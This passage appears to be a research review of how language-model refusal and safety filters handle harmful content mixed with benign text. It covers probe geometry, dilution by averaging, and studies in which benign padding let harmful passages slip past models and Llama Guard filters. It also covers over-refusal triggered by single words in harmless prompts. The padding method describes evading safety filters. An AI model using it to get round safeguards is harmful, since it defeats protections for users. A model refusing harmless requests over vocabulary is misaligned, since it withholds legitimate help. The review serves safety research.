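*Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) fits a safe region with many flat faces after a small nonlinear encoder transforms the activations. The region is convex in the encoded features but not necessarily in the activations.

Other ways of combining probes give safe regions that are not convex. Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023), in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, point out that joining convex regions with "and" gives a convex region, while joining them with "or" may not. Consider a detector that flags an activation only if both of its two numbers exceed 0.5. It clears (2, 0) and (0, 2) but flags their midpoint, (1, 1). Its safe region is the L-shaped set of points where one number *or* the other is at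 most 0.5. The detector can therefore catch a combination of two harmless parts, but it also clears any input that exceeds 0.5 on only one number.

Tětková and colleagues also measured convexity in trained networks for images, audio, text, human movement and medical images. They took pairs of examples that a network put in the same class, placed ten evenly spaced points on the line between their activations, and ran each point through the remaining layers. Their convexity score was the share of these points that the network still put in that class. They found approximate convexity in every domain, and fine-tuning generally increased it.

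The regions must be convex at the last layer because the final classifier's boundaries are flat, but they can be non-convex at earlier layers because later layers can bend the boundary. These experiments tested ordinary classification, not refusal, but they suggest that trained networks often treat averages much as a convex detector would.

### When a curved boundary can help

A nonlinear detector has an advantage if mixtures lie where natural benign inputs do not. For example, if benign activations form a U-shaped curve through (−2, 4), (0, 0) and (2, 4), and a harmful request lies at (0, 8), then a mixture of (0, 0) with the harmful request, at a harmful share of 0.25, lies at (0, 2), inside the U. No straight line can separate (0, 2) from all three benign points, because it is inside the triangle they form. A detector with a curved boundary along the inside of the U can flag the mixture.

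At a harmful share of 1%, the mixture lies at (0, 0.08). If ordinary benign prompts vary by more than that around (0, 0), the mixture is indistinguishable from one of them. A more flexible boundary does not help in that case, because any detector gives the same score to two inputs with the same activation.

Partial overlap between the two groups also sets a precise limit on detection. If the distributions of benign and mixed activations overlap by 90%, no detector can have a true-positive rate more than 10 percentage points above its false-positive rate. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it would catch at most 11% of the mixed inputs. This applies to any detector that reads only those activations, whether it is a linear probe or a large neural network.

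When averaging has removed the difference, the information may still be available at other tokens, such as those of the harmful sentence, so it matters which tokens are read. A curved boundary helps with a different problem, where the mixture is distinctive but on the wrong side of a hyperplane.

### Adding parts instead of averaging them

Dilution depends on the shares of the prompt's parts summing to 1. If the parts' contributions are added together instead, benign text does not necessarily weaken a harmful signal.

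Suppose each part of the prompt shifts the activation by some amount from a reference v₀, such as the average activation on harmless prompts. The score of the whole prompt is then the score of v₀ plus one contribution from each part. Benign text that contributes nothing to the score leaves the harmful part's contribution unchanged, however long the text is.

The starting point matters because an activation of all zeros is not neutral. Marshall and colleagues found that setting the refusal component to zero made one model, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, produce nonsense, whereas setting it to its average on harmless inputs kept the output coherent. Adding two complete activations would also double-count what they have in common.

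The table below compares the two rules when the harmful part contributes 1. The last column shows a prompt with only benign parts, each of which contributes a little towards refusal.

| Number of benign parts | Average, benign parts at 0 | Sum, benign parts at 0 | Sum, benign parts at −0.1 | Sum without the harmful part, benign parts at +0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
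| 4 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 19 | 0.05 | 1 | −0.9 | 1.9 |

With a threshold of 0.5, averaging misses the harmful part once there are a few benign parts. A sum still detects it if the benign parts contribute zero, but can miss it if each contributes a small negative amount. A sum can also flag a long harmless text because small positive contributions accumulate. Experiments on long inputs could therefore distinguish averaging from adding, since the two should produce different errors.

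A transformer does some of both, because attention averages across tokens and the residual stream adds up the results.

### Combinations of two features

Whether a linear detector can capture compositional harm depends on the rule that makes the combination harmful.

Let A and B be two features that are either absent (0) or present (1), and suppose that the activation records each on its own axis. The table shows when an input is harmful under three rules:

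| A | B | Harmful if A and B | Harmful if A without B | Harmful if exactly one is present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no | no | no |
| 1 | 0 | no | yes | yes |
| 0 | 1 | no | no | yes |
| 1 | 1 | yes | no | no |
| **Linear test** | | A + B > 1.5 | A − B > 0.5 | none exists |

The almond cake for a guest with a nut allergy is an example of "A and B". Each feature scores 1, below the threshold, but together they score 2. "A without B" describes requests that are harmful only if something is missing, such as opening a locked door without the owner's permission. A linear probe handles this by giving permission a negative weight.

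The rule in the last column is exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two things holds. Blood transfusions would follow this rule if every donor and patient had either type A or type B blood. A transfusion would be safe when their types match and dangerous when exactly one of them has type A. Neither person's type makes the transfusion more dangerous by itself, so no fixed weights on the two types can separate the safe transfusions from the dangerous ones.

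The proof takes one line. For any linear score,

s(1, 0) + s(0, 1) = s(0, 0) + s(1, 1)

because each side contains both weights once and the constant twice. Exclusive-or requires both scores on the left to be above zero and both on the right to be zero or below, which is impossible. Of the sixteen yes-or-no rules for two features, only exclusive-or and its opposite lack a linear test. The exceptions become the norm with more features: with four, only 1,882 of 65,536 rules have a linear test.

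Compositional harm therefore does not by itself rule out a linear detector. Most everyday examples, including the almond cake, seem closer to "A and B" or "A without B" than to a matching rule. But a probe may not find a suitable hyperplane even if one exists. If the training data contain only inputs with neither feature and harmful inputs with both, a boundary halfway between their averages is at A + B = 1. Inputs with only one feature are then exactly on the boundary, so the slightest variation could cause a false alarm. Training on harmless inputs with a single feature would improve the boundary.

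For a linear probe to detect "A and B", the network must also represent the combination as (1, 1), the sum of a part at (1, 0) and a part at (0, 1). If the network averages the parts instead, the combination is at (0.5, 0.5), the midpoint of two harmless inputs. Any linear detector that classifies both parts as harmless will also classify this midpoint as harmless, because the region on each side of a linear boundary is convex.

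A linear probe can read even exclusive-or if earlier layers compute it and store the result along its own direction. *Compressed Computation* (2025), which analyses a toy network for computing the "and" of many input pairs, reports an observation by Marks that directions for exclusive-or are common in models. In the toy network, a linear readout could recover exclusive-or, but the readout's largest weight was about 13.3, compared with 4 for a single feature. Standard training methods penalise large weights, so a probe will tend to rely on the single feature when both fit its training data.

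Minsky and Papert (1969) similarly warned in *Perceptrons*, an early study of linear classifiers, that a rule can have a linear test in principle but need weights too extreme to be practical.

Evidence is mixed on whether probes can read the exclusive-or of two features in language models. In the online discussion *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, one participant reported a preliminary replication in which probes were more than 90% accurate on each of two features but at most 75% accurate on their exclusive-or. A probe for "or" would also reach 75%, because it gives the right answer in three of the four cases. Another participant suggested that exclusive-or becomes readable as a side effect when one feature's presence slightly changes how the model represents the other.

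*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes the strong claim that networks represent all features as directions from the weak claim that they represent some features this way. It also notes that evidence for one feature does not establish that another is represented as a direction. Days of the week, for instance, lie on a circle rather than along a single direction. A direction for openly harmful requests therefore does not guarantee that there is one for harm that arises from a mismatch.

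### What has to be true of real models

The dilution argument needs three empirical premises: that the network averages the parts of a prompt, that the decision depends on one summary vector, and that training has not placed mixtures on the harmful side.

One mathematical reason to expect some averaging is that an attention head's output is a weighted average, with positive weights that sum to 1. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) explain this in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* and prove that if the scores behind the weights stay within fixed bounds, each token's weight shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the number of tokens n grows.

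But λ in the mixing formula is then a share of attention, which can be far larger than the share of text. Suppose ten harmful tokens each have an attention score 4 points above the benign tokens. Among 1,000 tokens, they make up 1% of the text but receive about 36% of the attention, because each receives e⁴ ≈ 55 times as much as a benign token. Among 10,000 tokens, they receive about 5%. For them to keep the same share, the gap in scores would have to grow with the logarithm of the length, as *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) also derives. The theorem covers extreme lengths, but whether dilution matters at ordinary lengths depends on the score gaps a model has learned. The MLPs can also transform the signal before and after each averaging step.

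A probe that reads only the last token uses a single summary vector by construction. A model may instead use several positions and layers, including those of its own chain of thought. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows that the signal separating harmful from harmless requests can weaken at one position but remain strong a few tokens earlier. After benign fine-tuning had weakened refusal, probes retrained on the new activations separated the two kinds of request as well as before at the end of the request. At the last token of the template, where researchers usually measure refusal, the retrained probes kept only 0.67 of the original separation, and the original probes kept 0.38.

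The premise about training applies to both the detector and the model. Arditi and colleagues computed refusal directions from prompts that were each entirely harmful or entirely benign. A feature for "harmful" and a feature for "harmful or mixed, but not both" would fit the labels of such prompts equally well, but only the first would be present in a harmful request surrounded by benign text. A preference for small weights makes the first, simpler feature more likely, but the data do not rule out the second.

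Developers can train the model itself on mixed inputs, with refusals or partial answers as the correct responses. The mixing formula treats the activations as fixed, but this training changes them. The model could learn to give harmful tokens more attention, or to write a strong harm signal into later tokens whenever it detects a harmful one. Mixed inputs would then lie on the harmful side of the final boundary even if that boundary were linear.

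## How models behave when harmful and benign content are mixed

If mixing dilutes a harm signal, models should miss harmful content more often as the benign text around it grows, and several models do. But most of the evidence comes from small or old models, and we cannot tell from behaviour alone whether averaging inside the network is the cause.

### Finding harmful sentences in a long list

Ghorbanpour and Fraser tested the open models Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. Each prompt was a numbered list of unrelated sentences, and the model had to return the numbers of the harmful ones. The sentences came from three collections of social media posts and Wikipedia comments, one each for hate speech, offensive language and toxic language. The relevant measures are recall, which is the true-positive rate, and precision, which is the share of listed sentences that are harmful.

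When the models saw one sentence at a time, they found most of the harmful ones but raised many false alarms:

| Collection | Share of sentences that are harmful | Recall across the three models | Precision across the three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 38% | 71% to 90% | 48% to 59% |
| Offensive language | 33% | 77% to 89% | 43% to 55% |
| Toxic language | 11% | 94% to 98% | 28% to 47% |

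Recall was lower for sentences in long lists than for the same sentences presented one at a time. The clearest evidence of dilution comes from an experiment that kept the number of harmful sentences fixed and added harmless ones, up to a total of 200 sentences. Recall and precision both fell in all three models.

Ghorbanpour and Fraser also fixed the length of the list and raised the harmful share from 5% to 50%. Recall and precision both rose. Part of the gain in precision, but none of the gain in recall, follows arithmetically from the higher share. For example, a model that flags 90% of harmful sentences and 20% of harmless ones has a precision of 19% when 5% of the sentences are harmful, and 82% when half are. Macro-F1, which averages a model's performance on the harmful and harmless classes, peaked at a harmful share of about 25%. Above that share, the models kept finding more of the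 harmful sentences but also mislabelled more of the harmless ones.

The models flagged close to the true number of harmful sentences in a list, but they were less accurate about which sentences were harmful. They did best when the harmful sentences came at the beginning of the list and generally worst when they came at the end. They found explicit abuse more easily than implicit abuse. In a single-sentence test, Qwen2.5 caught 87% of explicitly offensive sentences and 59% of implicitly offensive ones. Most of these experiments used 600 to 6,000 tokens, but the share of harmful sentences had a similar effect at 15,000 and 30,000 tokens in the two models that accept such long inputs.

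A model can have lower recall when listing harmful sentences without refusing less often, because the two tasks differ. A model asked to list harmful sentences is instructed what to look for and must judge every sentence. It needs to detect only one to refuse, but in that case it has not been instructed to look. If a model has an independent 50% chance of detecting each of ten harmful sentences, its expected recall is 50%, but it will detect at least one 99.9% of the time.

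### Harmful text inside a harmless task

Chu and colleagues measured refusal more directly. They asked nine models to perform nine ordinary tasks, such as translating, summarising or explaining, on each of 1,357 harmful passages. A model without safety training had written the passages, which averaged about 311 tokens. OpenAI's Moderation API, an automatic classifier, labelled each response as harmful or not, and its labels matched those of human annotators about 81% of the time.

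| Model | Harmful responses, averaged over the nine tasks |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 4.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 8.7% |
| Gemma 7B | 11.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 21.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 35.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38.9% |
| Vicuna 7B | 43.2% |
| Qwen3 30B | 43.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.8% |

A separate count in the same paper implies a rate of about 2% for Llama 3. Newer models were not consistently safer by this measure. For example, GPT-5.2 gave harmful responses more often than GPT-4 Turbo.

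The task affected how often models gave harmful responses at least as much as the choice of model did. On average, models responded harmfully in 51.2% of cases when translating, 40.0% when summarising and 35.2% when explaining. The rate was 7.1% for "topic writing", in which the model takes a subject from the passage but supplies most of the content itself. The kind of harm also mattered, with graphic violence leading to harmful responses in an average of 4.8 of the nine tasks and hate speech in 0.9.

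### How much the harmful share matters for refusal

Chu and colleagues tested dilution by building inputs of about 1,000 tokens from ten segments and varying how many were harmful. They tested six older models, but not GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro or Qwen3, using 94 hate passages. Human annotators judged the responses.

In translation tasks, four of the six models gave fewer harmful responses when all of the text was harmful than when a tenth of it was. The drop was 49 percentage points for Gemma, 34 for Llama 2, 32 for GPT-4 Turbo and 29 for Llama 3, though the rates did not fall steadily as the harmful share rose. GPT-3.5 Turbo rarely refused to translate anything, so the harmful share had almost no effect on it. Vicuna's output became erratic on mixed text, which made its results hard to interpret. The effect was much smaller in topic writing, where GPT-4 Turbo's rate differed by only 7.4 points.

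These results fit dilution, but position could explain some of the apparent effect of harmful share. The harmful segments always came first, so a larger harmful share also brought harmful text closer to the end of the input. In a separate test of position, Gemma and GPT-4 Turbo gave the fewest harmful responses when the harmful passage came last. When the task was to list harmful sentences, models instead did worst when those sentences came at the end, which is another reason not to treat the two tasks as interchangeable.

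In the first of two further experiments with entirely harmful text, Chu and colleagues lengthened the input by repeating the same passage. This made little difference to most models, as averaging would predict, because repeating a passage doesn't change the average. But as the input approached the maximum length, harmful responses rose by up to 8 points for Llama 2 and up to 21 points for Llama 3.

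The second experiment compared five copies of one passage with five different passages. All the passages were harmful in both cases, but GPT-4 Turbo's rate of harmful responses was 30 percentage points lower with the different passages, so the harmful share of the input does not determine refusal by itself. A model that refuses whenever any one passage looks harmful enough would produce this result, because five different passages are more likely to include one that triggers refusal. A model that averages across passages could also produce it if the added passages were more recognisably harmful than the first.

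### Larger losses in external filters

Many services also screen inputs with a separate classifier before the model sees them. Chu and colleagues tested four such filters on the hate passages, first alone and then within longer benign text, where the harmful part made up roughly a fifth of the total. They also tried screening the longer text in pieces of up to 300 words. The table gives the share of cases in which the input passed the filter and GPT-5.2 then produced a harmful translation:

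| Filter | Passage alone | Within benign text | Within benign text, screened in pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 5.3% | 89.4% | 34.0% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0% | 95.7% | 17.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0% | 75.5% | 3.2% |
| Moderation API | 0% | 5.3% | 1.1% |

The Llama Guard filters lost most of their effect when they judged the longer text as a whole. Screening the text in pieces restored much of that effect, as one would expect if the benign text had been masking the harmful part. But the measure counts only harmful responses, so it does not show how many harmless documents this method would block.

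The Moderation API held up far better, which suggests that dilution at this length need not badly weaken a filter. But the API had an advantage, because Chu and colleagues kept only passages it had flagged when they assembled the dataset.

### What an instruction to check for harm changes

Telling a model to check the supplied text for harm before translating it sharply reduced harmful responses. The rate of harmful responses fell below 5% for five of the six older models, and from 100% to 27.7% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The models also acted in line with their own verdicts in more than 93.5% of cases. Chu and colleagues conclude that the models can tell harmful from harmless content but do not always use that ability.

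The experiment cannot fully support this conclusion, because all 94 passages were harmful. An instruction that made a model refuse everything would have scored even better. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separate the two possibilities using signal detection theory. If H is the share of unsafe requests a model refuses and F is the share of safe ones it refuses, then

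discriminability: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. A higher d′ means that the model separates the two kinds of request better. A lower c means only that it is readier to refuse, much like lowering a probe's threshold.

Across 13 models, more explicit system prompts lowered the average criterion from 0.51 to 0.36, while d′ stayed close to 2.4. This corresponds roughly to refusals rising from 75% to 80% of unsafe requests and from 4.6% to 5.8% of safe ones. The gain from a safety check could likewise come partly from a general readiness to refuse. However, Gupta and Tanwisuth did not test harmful text inside harmless tasks, where an instruction to inspect a document may do more than a general reminder about safety. They also tested three of their models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on only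 28 to 30 ordinary requests each.

### Whether translation should count as a failure

The high rates for translation are a problem only if a model should refuse to translate harmful text. Chu and colleagues base their professional standard on the International Association of Professional Translators and Interpreters' code of ethics, which requires members to turn down material that could harm the public interest. They also cite the case of a man who was convicted in the United States of supporting al-Qaeda and whose activities included translating extremist books and videos.

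However, a user who asks for a translation of harmful text already has the text and may have a good reason to want it in another language. A content moderator may need to review posts in a language they cannot read, and a court interpreter has to translate a threat accurately. Some of Gupta and Tanwisuth's system prompts therefore tell the model to translate or summarise harmful content instead of refusing, provided that this does not enable harm.

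A sensible rule would probably depend on what the translation lets the reader do. Translating instructions for making a weapon makes them usable to someone who could not read the original, whereas translating an insult mostly tells the reader what was said. The automatic classifier cannot make this distinction and will usually flag a faithful translation of a passage it has already flagged, so the translation score largely measures whether the model translated the passage.

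Harmful responses are harder to defend when the model supplies the material itself. In the two tasks that drew least on the supplied passage, harmful responses averaged only 7.1% for topic writing and 9.5% for style writing. Gemini 3 Pro, however, gave harmful responses in 41.4% of style-writing cases, and those responses contained little of the supplied text.

### Ambiguous requests and partial answers

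Dual-use requests differ from the cases so far, in which the harmful content is in the text. The information requested could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and the request does not make clear which. The best response is often a partial answer, which OpenAI's safe-completion training rewards.

OpenSafeIntent, a benchmark by Uppaal and colleagues, has 115 sets of benign, malicious and ambiguous requests for the same task, plus four rewordings of each ambiguous request. They tested 20 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scoring safe responses by their helpfulness and giving unsafe ones zero. On the ambiguous requests, GPT-5.4 scored highest, with 0.63 out of 1, and the average was 0.48. Most of the loss came from unsafe responses. When a model responded safely to both the benign and the ambiguous version, its score was only 0.04 lower on the ambiguous one.

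Uppaal and colleagues also sorted the responses to ambiguous requests by type:

| Type of response | Share of responses | Share of these that were unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| General answer to the original request | 22.0% | 58.1% |
| Concrete answer to a safer version of the request | 54.2% | 18.7% |
| Direct answer to the original request | 21.6% | 52.1% |

Outright refusals made up only about 2%.

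A single refuse-or-comply signal does not explain this pattern well. General answers were unsafe slightly more often than direct ones, because they could still reveal a useful mechanism or weak point. If responses lay on one scale from full compliance to refusal, general answers would be closer to refusal and should therefore be safer. Models may also have chosen general answers for the riskiest requests, which would raise the unsafe rate for those answers. The safest common response changed the task instead of giving less of the same answer.

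The problem is worse when a request has a harmless part and a harmful part. A threshold on a single score classifies the request as a whole, so the model either refuses the harmless part or answers the harmful one. To reply well, the model has to judge each part separately and follow both judgements throughout its reply.

Some models seem to fail at this last step. After a model had given an unsafe response, Uppaal and colleagues showed it the request again and asked whether the request called for an unrestricted answer, a limited answer or a refusal. GPT-5.4 usually chose a limited answer or a refusal, so it could identify a risk that it had not acted on. Other models more often chose the unrestricted answer. GPT-5.4's result resembles the gap that Zhao and colleagues found between registering harm and refusing. However, the follow-up question draws attention to safety, so the model may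 not have made the same judgement the first time.

Responses to ambiguous requests also varied with the wording. Given five wordings of the same request, models responded safely to all five in 53% of cases, unsafely to all five in 21%, and safely to only some in the remaining 25%. Some of this variation may come from the grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6. On ambiguous requests, its harm scores differed from the average human score by 0.78 points on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 0.56 for a typical human annotator.

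### Training on requests with two intents

Developers could try to teach partial answers directly, using requests that contain both a harmless and a harmful part. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) did this with a Llama 3 model and Mistral 7B in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*.

Huang and colleagues first looked at purely harmful prompts. Over 30% of responses received the lowest possible score for helpfulness, and generating 64 responses per prompt instead of 16 did not produce better ones. They argue that this is because it is hard for any response to such prompts to be both safe and helpful. When a request also has a harmless part, the model can answer that part and decline the rest.

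They used a language model to fuse harmful and harmless requests, and had the model being trained write eight responses to each. They discarded any fused request whose responses were all safe or all unsafe. For each remaining request, they paired the safe response that a reward model scored highest with the unsafe one it scored lowest. A blanket refusal would be safe, but it would tend to score lower than a safe response that also dealt with the harmless part. They then used direct preference optimisation to make the safe response in each pair more likely relative to the unsafe one. They replaced the purely harmful requests in the training data with 5,856 fused ones.

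The table compares the results with those of the strongest of eight other methods, in a version of the experiment that also trained for truthfulness:

| Model | Training | Safe responses to harmful prompts | Win rate for helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Before preference training | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| Llama 3 | Strongest other method | 87.3% | 71.6% |
| Llama 3 | With fused requests | 99.7% | 76.6% |
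| Mistral 7B | Before preference training | 20.2% | 26.8% |
| Mistral 7B | Strongest other method | 78.0% | 75.5% |
| Mistral 7B | With fused requests | 99.2% | 82.0% |

These gains are large, but they were measured on requests with a single intent. The harmful prompts came from AdvBench and the helpfulness prompts from AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions. The only evidence on a mixed request is one worked example, in which the trained Llama 3 model declined the harmful half and answered the other. Llama Guard 3 both selected the safe responses for training and judged safety in the final test, so the models may have learned that classifier's particular standards. A direct test would use new mixed requests and score separately whether the model withheld the harmful part and whether it answered the harmless one.

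## How the parts of a prompt combine inside the network

Measuring a network's activations can be a more direct test of whether it averages its input than observing its behaviour. In some measurements a single word outweighs the rest of the prompt, and in others a harm signal fades before it reaches the last token.

### Where averaging comes from and what can undo it

An attention head outputs a weighted average of the tokens' value vectors, which hold the information each token contributes to that head. *Normalized Attention Without Probability Cage* (Richter and Wattenhofer, 2020) points out that this confines the output to the convex hull of the value vectors, the smallest convex set that contains them all. If benign tokens have a value of 0 along some direction and harmful tokens have a value of 10, the head's output along that direction cannot exceed 10. If the harmful tokens receive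 a tenth of the attention, the output is 1.

*Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2019) extends this limit from one head to a whole transformer. Replacing one earlier token in an input of n tokens changes the last activation by at most C/n, where C is a constant that depends on the model's weights. Suppose that harmful and harmless activations lie 1 unit apart and that C is 500. At 10,000 tokens, replacing one token can move the last activation by at most 0.05. At 100 tokens the bound is 5, which is too loose to rule out a move from harmful to harmless. Like the earlier limit on attention weights, this theorem is therefore of little use for ordinary prompts.

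Layer normalisation, which rescales each vector to a standard size, can restore a signal that averaging has shrunk. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (2022) describes small hand-built transformers for tasks in which one symbol decides the answer, such as whether a string of bits begins with 1. Without normalisation, the transformers answered correctly on strings of up to 1,000 symbols, but their confidence fell towards chance as the strings grew. With exact normalisation, confidence did not depend on length. Practical versions add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero, which made confidence fall with length again, though less.

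Normalisation rescales the whole vector, so it restores a shrunken harm signal only if everything else in the vector has shrunk too. It turns (0.01, −0.01) into (1, −1), but a harm signal of 0.01 among components close to 1 stays close to 0.01.

An MLP can treat the components differently. Suppose averaging leaves a harm signal a, equal to the share of attention that goes to harmful tokens. Two units of an MLP can compute

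20 × max(0, a − 0.05) − 20 × max(0, a − 0.1)

which has this effect:

| Signal after averaging | Signal after the MLP |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.075 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 |

With a threshold of 0.5, a detector that reads the averaged signal misses every input in which harmful tokens get less than half of the attention. After the MLP, a detector with the same threshold catches every input in which they get more than 7.5%. The straight-line mixing formula no longer predicts this critical share.

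### One word against a whole prompt

Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, measured how much a single word can change refusal in eight open models with up to 27 billion parameters. In the first experiment, they inserted one harm word, unrelated to the request, into 130 harmful prompts that every model had answered at least some of the time. The models responded to each version ten times.

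| Model | Refusal rate without the word | Rise with the word at the start | In the middle | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 10% | 2 points | 0 | 10 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 22% | 21 | 12 | 38 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 22% | 37 | 21 | 37 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 17% | 34 | 21 | 46 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 22% | 37 | 21 | 49 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3% | 10 | 8 | 29 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 4% | 9 | 7 | 18 |
| Phi-4-mini | 4% | 7 | 4 | 11 |

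The word had the least effect in the middle of the prompt in all eight models, whereas a plain average would give the same result wherever the word stood. When asked in a separate chat, Qwen3.5 4B could often name the inserted word with more than 90% probability, and refusal on those prompts still rose by 19 to 33 points, depending on the position, so the models were not simply failing to notice that the word was out of place.

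These prompts were already harmful, so the word may only have mattered because the model was already close to refusing. In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues used 20 harmless prompts that Qwen3.5 4B refused less than 1% of the time. They appended each of ten words, mostly slurs and sexual terms, and the refusal rate rose by 37 percentage points more than it did with neutral words of matched length.

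This is hard to explain if each word counts according to its share of the text. Zhang and colleagues found these words using harmless prompts of 90 to 170 words, so one added word makes up about 1% of the prompt. By the mixing formula, a word with a 1% share can push the prompt over the threshold only if the word's own score is more than 99 times as far above the threshold as the prompt's score is below it.

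The ten words, however, were extreme cases chosen from a scan of 71,583. In 98.6% of the refusals, the model also treated the added word as something the user had asked for. One word can change what a request means, so these refusals may not be crude reactions to vocabulary. The experiment is evidence against averaging by length, but it doesn't separate the effect of the word itself from the effect of the new reading of the prompt.

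### Splitting the shift into its components

To see what the word does to the activations, Zhang and colleagues crossed 96 prompts with 24 pairs of words. Each pair had a harm word and a neutral word of the same length. They appended both words to every prompt in turn and recorded the activations at the last two tokens before the reply. Subtracting the neutral version from the harmful one gives a shift D for each combination of prompt p and word pair w, free of whatever the two versions have in common. They then split the shift into four parts:

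D = μ + A_p + B_w + I_pw

Here μ is the average shift over all combinations, A_p is what a particular prompt adds to that average, B_w is what a particular word adds, and the interaction I_pw is whatever remains.

An invented example with two prompts, two words and one-number activations shows how this works:

| | Word 1 | Word 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| Prompt 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
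| Average | 4 | 2 | 3 |

The shared part is 3. Prompt 1 adds 2 and prompt 2 subtracts 2, while word 1 adds 1 and word 2 subtracts 1. For prompt 1 with word 1, these add up to 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, but the actual shift is 7, so the interaction is 1. The squares of the four shifts sum to 60. The shared part accounts for 36 of this, the prompts for 16, and the words and the interaction for 4 each.

In Qwen3.5 4B, the shares of the squared size at the first of the two tokens were:

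| Component | Share |
|---|---|
| Shared by all prompts and words | 0.30 |
| Prompt | 0.32 |
| Word | 0.15 |
| Interaction | 0.23 |

The shared part is twice as large as the part specific to each word, so different harm words push the activation in much the same direction. For 21 of the 24 words, the average shift had a cosine similarity of 0.82 to 0.96 with the shared part. The three exceptions were all weapon words and had the weakest effect on refusal.

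If the last activation were a plain average over n tokens, replacing a neutral word with a harmful one would change it by the difference between the two words' vectors divided by n. The rest of the prompt would matter only through its length, so for prompts of equal length the prompt and interaction components would be zero. Both would also be zero if the network simply added the parts. In the measurements, the two components together make up 55% of the squared size. Under averaging, differences in length could explain some of this, but only by scaling the same shifts. The effect of a word probably depends on the text around it in ways that neither rule captures.

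Zhang and colleagues also checked that the shared part matters for behaviour. When they recomputed it from some of the prompts and words, 95% of the shifts in the remaining ones had a positive component along it. Larger components came with larger rises in refusal (rank correlation 0.65 after removing the average effect of each prompt and word). In all eight models, subtracting 1.5 times the model's own shared shift undid 41% to 92% of the rise that an added word had caused. Adding the same amount to unmodified prompts raised refusal by 4 to 39 points, while equally large shifts in random directions changed it by at most 2.

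### What produces the shift

Because the residual stream is a running total, researchers can divide a shift among the components that produced it. In Qwen3.5 4B, the MLPs contributed 73% of the shift along the shared direction, nearly all of it from layer 18 of 32 onwards. Direct attention to the harm word contributed 1%, and the attention heads did not attend to harm words more than to their neutral counterparts.

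An MLP works on one token at a time, so the late MLPs at the end of the prompt cannot read the harm word directly. Other components must have carried the information there first, in a form that did not yet lie along the shared direction, and the late MLPs then converted it. Two measurements support this. Value vectors at the word's own token distinguished new harm words from neutral ones with 92% to 98% accuracy, so the information was there for attention to pick up. When a word's activation was read outside any prompt, its component along the shared direction had no meaningful positive relationship with the word's eventual effect. The 73% therefore measures which components turn the information into a push towards refusal, and attention may still matter a great deal for moving it.

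The mixing formula assumes that each part of a prompt has a score along the detector's direction before mixing, and that mixing averages those scores. If late MLPs create most of the score after the parts have combined, the parts' separate scores are poor predictors of the whole prompt's score.

One result does look like averaging. In the scan, Zhang and colleagues appended each of the 71,583 words to two sets of harmless prompts. On prompts that the model wrongly refused, 70% of the words moved the activation away from refusal. On prompts that it almost never refused, fewer than 5% did. A typical word therefore lowered the scores of high-scoring prompts and raised those of low-scoring ones, much as averaging with neutral text would. These shifts were small, with medians of about a tenth of the standard deviation across a set of borderline prompts. Some wording changes lower refusal by much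 more, on both harmful and harmless prompts, so part of a model's caution depends on vocabulary and not on what the user is requesting.

The breakdown by component comes from a single model, Qwen3.5 4B, in which only 8 of the 32 layers use standard attention. The other 24 use Gated DeltaNet, which keeps a running memory and updates it at each token, so its output is not a weighted average. The Gated DeltaNet layers contributed 24% of the shift and the standard attention layers 3%. The split between components could be quite different in a conventional transformer, although the effects on refusal appeared in all four model families.

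### How the signal changes after the harmful word

In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) followed the signal through Qwen2.5 3B, a conventional transformer. They used 40 pairs of prompts in which changing the key word made a harmful request harmless. They copied activations from the harmful prompt into the model's run on the harmless one, at one token and three neighbouring layers at a time, and checked whether the model now refused.

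Copying had no effect before the key word because the two prompts are identical up to that point. The effect was strongest at the tokens immediately after the key word, in the middle layers. It then weakened, and partly recovered at the last token. The most effective layers were deeper at later tokens. These prompts were short, so a refusal signal can weaken even without paragraphs of benign text in between. A probe on the last token gets a usable signal, but not the strongest one available.

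The model's own reply can also weaken the signal. In *Bleeding Pathways*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that activations during harmful and safe replies become harder to tell apart as the reply goes on. They argue that this forces a model to decide early whether to comply, and makes it likely to miss harmful intent that only becomes clear later.

Training is a more plausible cause of this than dilution by benign text. If nearly all the refusals in the training data start with the first words of the reply, the model has little training in recognising harm halfway through one. Dilution is a weaker explanation because a harmful reply usually contains more harmful text as it proceeds, so averaging over the whole reply should strengthen the signal.

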